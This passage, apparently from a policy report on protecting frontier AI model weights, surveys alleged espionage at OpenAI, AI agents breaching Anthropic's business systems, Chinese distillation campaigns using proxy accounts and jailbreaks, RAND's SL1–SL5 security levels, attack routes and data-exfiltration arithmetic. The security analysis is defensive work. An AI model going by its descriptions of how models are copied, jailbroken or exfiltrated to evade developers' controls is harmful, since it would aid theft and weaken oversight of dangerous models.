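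A more recent case at OpenAI also concerns conversations. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), someone had wrapped the device in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. On 5 October, security staff allegedly found a similar recorder in a bag belonging to Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined in July 2025. Police arrested him four days later.

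The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask where OpenAI's executives worked and met. Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build a "continuous audio recorder". Officials say the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Alfozan pleaded not guilty, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026).

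Unlike the Ding case, this one has not gone to trial, so the complaint is only an accusation. Alfozan's Saudi nationality is not evidence that he was working for Saudi Arabia. If the account is accurate, OpenAI found the device far faster than Google found Ding's uploads, though a physical object in a busy room is easier to notice than a PDF among ordinary network traffic.

Later in October, the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours. The flaws were in administrative and sales programs, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which drew on the Washington Post's reporting. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages.

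Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it reached only limited information from IT, sales and human resources, including some customers' contact and account details. The agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its model, Claude. Anthropic said that its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

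The two companies agree that the break-in happened but disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral says it followed the standards for security research. Each company has a commercial interest in having its own view of the flaws' seriousness accepted.

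Anthropic is probably right that business systems are a long way from the weights, but a hostile intruder could still have used what Cathedral found. Salary records could help a spy choose whom to bribe, and internal messages could help a hacker impersonate a colleague. Anthropic's monitoring also caught only part of the activity, which is a little worrying.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI coding company Cognition, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems had become a huge problem for everyone. A security rule limited to the computers that hold model weights would not cover these applications.

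### How distillation works

A company can distill another developer's model without breaking into that developer's systems. It sends the model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model on the pairs until its model tends to answer in the same way. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

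Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a completed answer. Training on such examples can teach a model how to work through a problem as well as what to answer.

Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. Those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. A copier can also ask the model it is copying to invent tens of thousands of new tasks for its own model to practise on.

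Anthropic named three Chinese companies that it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
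| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |

The total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the companies bought access from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts and replace any account a developer closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the prompts used for copying with other customers' requests.

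Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies using internet addresses, payment methods and metadata (the technical details attached to each request). Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

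OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month in a letter to a House committee, saying it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" through new, disguised methods (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Google's threat intelligence team also reported in February that it had caught a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world, without naming any, and said it had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack frontier models directly.

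### The White House memorandum and the replies

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, issued memorandum NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. They used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. Jailbreaking means wording a prompt so that a model ignores its restrictions.

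Kratsios did not name any companies, and some of the coverage went further than he did. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks, but a distiller uses the same service as any other customer. The same article reports that Kratsios conceded the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals.

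The memorandum commits the government to share information with developers, help them coordinate, work with industry on best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but it does not require developers to do anything.

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry, according to *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said China takes protecting intellectual property seriously.

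DeepSeek's researchers had already responded to an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models. In material accompanying their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, they said that they had not deliberately trained on text from those models, but that some had probably entered the training data through ordinary web pages. That denial came before Anthropic's report and does not address Anthropic's evidence about Claude.

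O'Brien also points out that American companies build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it accuses Moonshot of doing.

It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It reports how many answers the companies collected, but not how much those answers improved the resulting models. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue for them, so it has a reason to attribute Chinese progress to copying.

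Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the companies, is more cautious. It infers from the scale and persistence of the campaigns that distillation is valuable to the companies, but says the public record does not show how central it is to any one company's work.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect, because well-chosen examples can change a model greatly late in training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller open-weight models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its own R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude could therefore matter if they were good examples, even though they made up only about 1 per cent of the total that Anthropic reported and contain far less text than a model's original training. Measuring the effect would require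 comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies could easily do that.

### Which duties would limit distillation

Better protection for model weights would not stop distillation, which requires only the model's answers. A developer at SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, could still sell a competitor millions of answers to use as training examples.

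A duty to verify customers would be more relevant. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often abused its access routes for educational users, security researchers and startups, and it has tightened checks on all three. The proxy networks also buy access through cloud companies that resell the models, so any such duty should cover those companies too.

Developers could also have a duty to look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A strict rule would push developers to suspend honest customers, especially businesses that send many similar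 requests.

Developers can make their models' answers less useful for training other models, for instance by showing only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards of this kind that would not make the service worse for legitimate customers. This may be difficult, because a customer who wants to check how a model reached its answer needs some of the same information as someone trying to copy the model.

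Sharing warnings between competitors may be the most promising measure. A network that one developer has blocked can move to another, which has to detect it again unless someone shares the details. Just Security reports that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that narrow exchanges of security information are lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Critical infrastructure status could help, since companies in a recognised sector get a forum for such exchanges. Designation might therefore do more against distillation than against the theft of weights, the threat its supporters usually emphasise.

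Other proposals focus on the copiers. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would have the government identify companies that extract abilities from American models, list them publicly and consider sanctions. The government would also assess how much each company relies on distillation, which would help fill the largest gap in the evidence. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips, which copiers still need to train their own models.

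In June President Trump told defence and intelligence officials to develop protocols against the theft and the copying of frontier models. They are to work with "willing private-sector companies", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, so a developer can decline to take part.

### Thefts that nobody has noticed

The known cases probably overrepresent careless thieves. Ding pitched his company at a public investor event and had a colleague scan his badge in front of security cameras. The people behind the LLaMA and Mistral leaks posted the files where anyone could find them. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights would try to avoid such mistakes, and it would have no reason to publish the files, since its copy would be worth more if the developer didn't know about the theft.

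Theft of data is also easy to miss, because it doesn't interrupt the developer's service. If the developer does notice, it may keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. The lack of a confirmed theft among the best-known cases is therefore weak evidence that no state has the weights of a closed frontier model.

It is also not evidence that a state has them. The argument for defending against the most capable states has to rest on their motives and on their past operations against other well-defended targets. RAND drew on those operations when it catalogued the ways to reach a model's weights. Intelligence agencies may know of attempts on AI developers that are still secret, so an official with the right clearance should ask them before relying on the public cases.

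Officials could also gather evidence from developers by asking how long they keep their network records and whether they would notice someone copying several terabytes over a few months. An authorised team could then test the second answer by trying to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights without alerting the security staff.

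## Estimating what a theft costs the developer and the public

A company deciding how much to spend on security normally counts only its own losses. If somebody steals its model, it loses part of its lead over competitors. The public may lose more, because the thief can run the model without safeguards and a hostile state can use it to close a military or economic gap. Economists call losses that fall on outsiders externalities. The case for compulsory security depends on these losses being large, because a developer could then spend an amount that makes business sense and still spend too little to protect the public.

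### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose better security would cost a developer $1 billion and cut the chance of a theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else another $50 billion.

The security lowers the chance of theft by 8 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $5 billion, so the reduction is worth 8 per cent of that, or $0.4 billion, to the company. It declines to buy the security because paying $1 billion would leave it $0.6 billion worse off. A theft would cost society as a whole, including the company, $55 billion, so the reduction is worth $4.4 billion to society, a net gain of $3.4 billion after paying for the security.

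The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse either result.

| Assumption | The company would pay if | Society would no longer gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Security costs $1 billion | It cost less than $0.4 billion | It cost more than $4.4 billion |
| The company would lose $5 billion | It would lose more than $12.5 billion | No figure changes the result |
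| The public would lose $50 billion | No figure changes the result | The public would lose less than $7.5 billion |
| The chance of theft falls by 8 points | It fell by more than 20 points, which is impossible from 10 per cent | It fell by less than about 1.8 points |

The company's estimated loss of $12.5 billion is the easiest figure to challenge. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* put Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion in August 2026, which makes the loss about ten weeks of revenue. If a theft would drive away that much business, a developer of Anthropic's size should buy the security without being required to.

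How much a developer loses when its model is stolen depends on who steals it. A competitor might use the model to take customers. An intelligence agency that kept the model for its own operations would not, and the developer might lose almost nothing. The developer therefore has the least financial reason to defend against intelligence agencies, which are the hardest attackers to stop.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the public's loss or for the chance of theft, and no theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been confirmed that could provide a basis for estimates, so the break-even figures are more useful than the totals. An official only has to decide whether a theft would probably cost the public more than $7.5 billion, not whether it would cost $50 billion. The $7.5 billion threshold is based on invented costs and may change once real ones replace them.

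### What a thief could do with a highly capable model

The best current evidence of public harm concerns hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software.

An attacker must find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. CPPPE's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, from the University of Maryland, reports that the model produced working exploits 181 times in a test on the Firefox browser, while the previous generation did so twice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks,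 most of them tests of exploit writing, and placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

It is less clear how much better the model is than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that 21 organisations together recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities on that budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

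Epoch AI still concluded that if these abilities became widely available, software makers would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. That is a good reason to think the public's loss could be large, although it isn't an estimate of the cost. Tests also tend to overstate how well an attacker would do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models against simulated company networks that have had no defenders watching for intruders.

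Once a stolen model is running outside the developer's service, the main safeguard left is its training to refuse dangerous requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. A thief with enough chips could also run many copies at once.

Besides hacking, a stolen model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments in chemistry and biology. Anthropic treats its most powerful models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. It relies partly on filters to block these requests, and a stolen copy would not have them.

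The strategic loss is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. A state that stole such a system could use it to build better ones if it had enough chips, in which case US spending on AI research would also have benefited a competitor.

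### The open-weight counterargument

The best objection to protecting model weights is that equivalent abilities will soon be freely available. Open-weight models trail the closed frontier by months, and their safeguards are as easy to remove as those of a stolen model. On this view, protecting the weights prevents only the harm that occurs between the theft and the release of an equivalent open model. China has less to gain from theft than other states, because its own companies make the best open-weight models. A government that spent heavily on guarding American weights would gain a short delay while slowing the developers it wanted to keep ahead.

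Recent measurements support the factual part of this argument. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of leading open models. As of 3 December 2026, a closed model had matched the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days earlier. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used a different index of general ability and found an average gap of four months between January and May.

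The gap in hacking is a little wider. AISI measured it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a similar figure in October for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The most recent result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November, which puts the gap at about five months.

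Open-weight models are already useful to attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used such fixes for Firefox to produce working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this with a freely downloadable model has less need to steal one.

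Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public's $50 billion loss in the worked example assumed two years in which only the thief had an unguarded copy, with the harm spread evenly at about $2.1 billion a month. If an equivalent open model arrives after six months, the theft causes $12.5 billion of public harm and the security is still worth buying. If it arrives after three months, the harm is about $6.3 billion and the security costs more than it saves. The break-even point is a little over three and a half months, well inside the range of the published estimates.

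Those estimates probably understate a thief's advantage. They start from the day a closed model became available, but a thief might take one that the developer has not released. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, which are harder to prepare for.

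Averages can also understate the gap on the most dangerous tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits and could not complete the hardest levels.

The objection also treats a theft as a single event. A spy service that got into a developer's systems and stayed there could take each new model as the developer finished it. It would then remain at the frontier, months ahead of everyone who relied on open-weight models.

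### When a few months matter

A few months help a lot if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Project Glasswing put this into practice. A thief who took Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had up to seven months before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download, starting while most of the flaws were still unfixed. An intruder who gets into a power company in that time may stay inside long after the company fixes the flaw.

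A lead of several months would matter even more during a war or a confrontation over Taiwan, when a temporary advantage could decide the outcome, or if AI began to accelerate its own development. With fast enough progress, a five-month lead could equal several years of progress at today's pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research group Lyptus that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 5.7 months, and that open models trail by about the same time. Even at this slower pace, a thief with the best closed model could attempt tasks about twice as long as someone using an open one.

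A short delay is worth much less when nobody can use it to prepare. Five extra months would do little to help a country prepare for a new biological weapon if vaccines and stockpiles take years. The months also matter little if the thief needs most of them to find chips and set up the model.

This makes the open-weight objection strong against a rule that covers every frontier model at all times, but weaker against one limited to models with a new and dangerous ability. The objection also depends on developers continuing to publish such models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsidered the danger of open models in October 2026, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". If governments or companies withheld the weights of the most capable models, theft would again be the main way to get a copy without safeguards.

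### What developers have promised

Several developers have published voluntary frameworks in which they promise stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's is the most detailed on security, and its public revision history shows what has changed.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3. It hopes and expects them to keep its weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but does not claim that they would resist the most capable states. It narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025. Until then, the standard had excluded only attacks by insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new version excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all insiders under a state's control. Anthropic first applied the standard later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4, as described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*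 (2025).

Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that worked for everyone was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This argument is reasonable for amateurs seeking help with a weapon, but weak for a state that wants one copy for its hackers. Bribing or threatening an employee is an obvious way for a state to get one.

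The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

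Anthropic recommends considerably stronger security for the industry than it promises to adopt on its own. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, it thinks the industry probably needs security at about RAND's SL4, one step below the top of the scale. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It would delay a highly capable model to meet the higher standard if it were clearly ahead of every competitor, or to match its competitors if they all had strong protections. Otherwise, it says of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained.

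Anthropic now also publishes dated security goals, which it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. One was to work out what its research would look like under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to give staff time for more basic improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal and built prototypes, but had set aside the physical controls "in favor of other work". Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of the basic improvements by July 2027, some months after the date by which it thinks its models might automate top-level research.

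The other three developers' frameworks, in the versions they published in 2025, vary in how clearly they identify the attacker:

- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2, which is meant to stop professional but opportunistic hackers, for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.
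- **OpenAI** required stronger security controls once a model reached what it called "High" capability, but did not tie them to RAND's levels.
- **Meta** promised to protect its most dangerous models against hacking as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Developers revise these documents often, so an official should check for later versions. Anthropic changed its own four times between the February rewrite and July 2026. Under the 2025 wording, none of the three developers promised to keep the best state hackers from stealing a model with the abilities Mythos Preview has since shown. Google DeepMind recommended a lower security level for cyberattack capabilities than Anthropic now recommends for its two most serious thresholds.

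### Whether self-interest is enough

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the case for leaving security to the companies. Developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their most valuable property, and the money and expertise to do it. Several have published frameworks though no law required them to. Google strengthened its security after finding that a version of Gemini was approaching the point where it could help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

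Anthropic's record also provides some evidence for this. Without being compelled to, the company began digitally signing all of its internal model traffic while building a tool to check that its models' answers come from untampered weights, and it has added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

Mitch and colleagues argue, however, that developers racing to build better models may see security as slowing them down, and may spend less on it if they believe their competitors are doing the same. They cite former employees of frontier developers who described a lax approach to safety and security. They also found that the published frameworks differ in their methods for assessing models, their criteria for increasing security and their planned controls. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had called fears about advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous", and a company that shared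 this view would have little reason to spend money on the public's behalf.

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure comes from Anthropic, which cited competition to explain its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic favours regulation, so the argument also supports its political position, and it acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. But the company gave up a promise that it had originally expected to be able to keep on its own.

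The postponed goal is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Anthropic moved the staff to other security work rather than to products, and it may well have been right to fix ordinary weaknesses first.

A developer acting in its own interest will probably pay for good defences against criminals and competitors, who threaten its revenue. It is much less likely to pay for defences against a state that steals quietly, because it bears little of that loss and customers cannot easily tell which company is better protected. In its June 2026 proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) classed the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident", alongside events that cause actual harm. This suggests that the company sees such theft as more than a loss of property.

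## Choosing how much security to require

A common way to set a security requirement for an AI developer is to name the strongest attacker it should be able to stop. RAND did this in 2024 with five levels, SL1 to SL5, and several developers and standards projects now use the same terms. For anyone writing a rule, the biggest step is from SL3, which should stop criminals and disloyal employees, to SL4, the first level that should stop foreign intelligence agencies. A rule that required only SL3 would leave out the attackers that developers have the least financial reason to stop.

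### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also searched public records of past attacks.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. It includes a route if there was evidence that somebody had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

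| Group | Routes | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to control a machine |
| Compromising login details | 4 | Tricking staff, or finding exposed passwords |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Breaking the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or a badly configured machine |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting AI software, or copying a model through its answers |
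| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines that are not online |
| Physical access | 7 | Entering a site or tampering with equipment |
| Supply chain | 3 | Getting in through a supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee |

A developer has to cover all nine groups, because excellent software defences do nothing about a technician who takes bribes.

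The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company that had only worried about criminals might have no defence against those eight.

The scores are expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about states, spies and physical break-ins. The scores may also be too low for states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

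### The five attackers

Each security level matches one class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, repeat the original definitions:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
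| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders are hard to place on this scale because they have far less money and skill than a criminal group but start with access. RAND put them at SL3 because defending well against them takes about as much investment as defending well against a criminal group.

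RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 SL4 attacks a year, and cited a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. States also reuse existing tools, so one more operation may cost them much less than the figures in the table.

A system that meets SL4 will only "likely" stop "most" of these operations. If each attempt against a developer had a 5 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds would be 64 per cent. A rule that requires SL4 should therefore also require the developer to detect and report intrusions.

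Designation as critical infrastructure would probably not bring a developer to SL4. RAND noted that, according to US intelligence, several foreign states can already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American critical infrastructure. It concluded that the requirements and resources in those sectors do not reliably keep foreign states out.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also put the measures for SL1 and SL2 in place.

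SL1 is ordinary good practice. The developer encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second login factor for sensitive accounts and normally installs software updates within two weeks.

At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. Only the relevant teams have access, and they log in with physical security keys. The developer prevents or finds stray copies of the weights on its network and has an outside firm try to break in. RAND did not design this level to stop insiders, and called them one of the biggest risks to a company that has reached it.

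Under SL3, even authorised staff can no longer freely read or copy the model's weights. Most of them use a hardened interface, a small and heavily checked program that passes requests to the model and returns only limited results. RAND suggested allowing at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The developer checks every employee's background and rescreens those with access to the weights every six months. It also maintains two independent layers of defence, so that one should hold if the other fails completely.

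At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software alone to protect the weights. It moves them to physically separate machines, uses hardware to limit outgoing data and bans phones nearby. It also uses confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed part of the processor that runs only approved code. If the design is sound, even the data centre's operator cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this technology, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical tampering. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, a security team of about 100, occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4.

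SL5 requires near-total isolation. The developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, or inside sealed devices that can run a model but cannot release its weights. It also supervises everyone who enters and maintains eight independent layers of security. RAND knew of no such sealed devices in 2024 and concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible".

Part of this may now be possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that proven technology is enough to build a highly secure site today for running models. Such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are much easier to serve this way than a mass-market chatbot.

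The experts disagreed about whether the top two levels would work. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer could therefore adopt every measure on the SL4 list and still fail to stop the attackers SL4 describes. RAND said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

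### Limiting how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data is one of the few measures whose effect is easy to calculate. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could move them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same transfer takes 200 days.

That gives the security team more than six months to notice. It also reduces what the thief gains, because a similar open-weight model might be free to download by the time the transfer finishes.

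A thief can shorten the wait by taking less data. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits shrinks 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, and models often still work fairly well afterwards. Many large models also consist of parts called experts, only some of which process any given word, and RAND warned that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. The last column below uses RAND's example of an SL4 limit, which allows data equal to 5 per cent of the weights' size to leave each year.

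| What the thief takes | Size | No cap (10 gigabits a second) | 10 gigabytes a day | 100 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 200 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 50 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 gigabytes | Under 2 minutes | 12.5 days | 15 months |

RAND therefore advised developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

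As an illustration for SL3, RAND suggested that approved researchers might each receive 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is enough to remove the whole 4-bit version of this model in ten months. A legislator should check these figures against the size of the models a rule covers before copying them into it.

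A tight limit can also restrict honest customers. Ten gigabytes of plain English text is about 1.7 billion words, or only 170 words per user for a service with ten million daily users. Images would use up the limit much faster. The SL4 example would allow only about 45 million words a day, which might work for a single machine but not for a data centre that serves a popular product.

The effect of a limit depends on where the developer applies it. RAND allows the protected area to be anything from one device to a whole data centre. If each of 1,000 machines has its own allowance, an attacker who controls them all can take a different piece from each. A limit around a single data centre may block legitimate traffic, since some companies link several sites with fast fibre to train one model. A rule would have to specify what the limit surrounds as well as how high it is.

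RAND's experts argued fiercely about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The arithmetic suggests that it suits storage and research systems better than a busy public service, because those systems have little reason to send out much data.

Limits on network traffic don't stop a thief from walking out with a drive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the removal of devices and storage among their attack routes. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, and confidential computing keeps the key inside the processor. Guards are still necessary, and at SL4, one person, or two acting together, should not be able to reach the machines without someone else's approval.

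### Where developers stand now

The leading developers are probably between SL2 and SL3, with some measures from higher levels. This judgement is based on partial evidence, because no outside body appears to have published ratings of them on RAND's scale.

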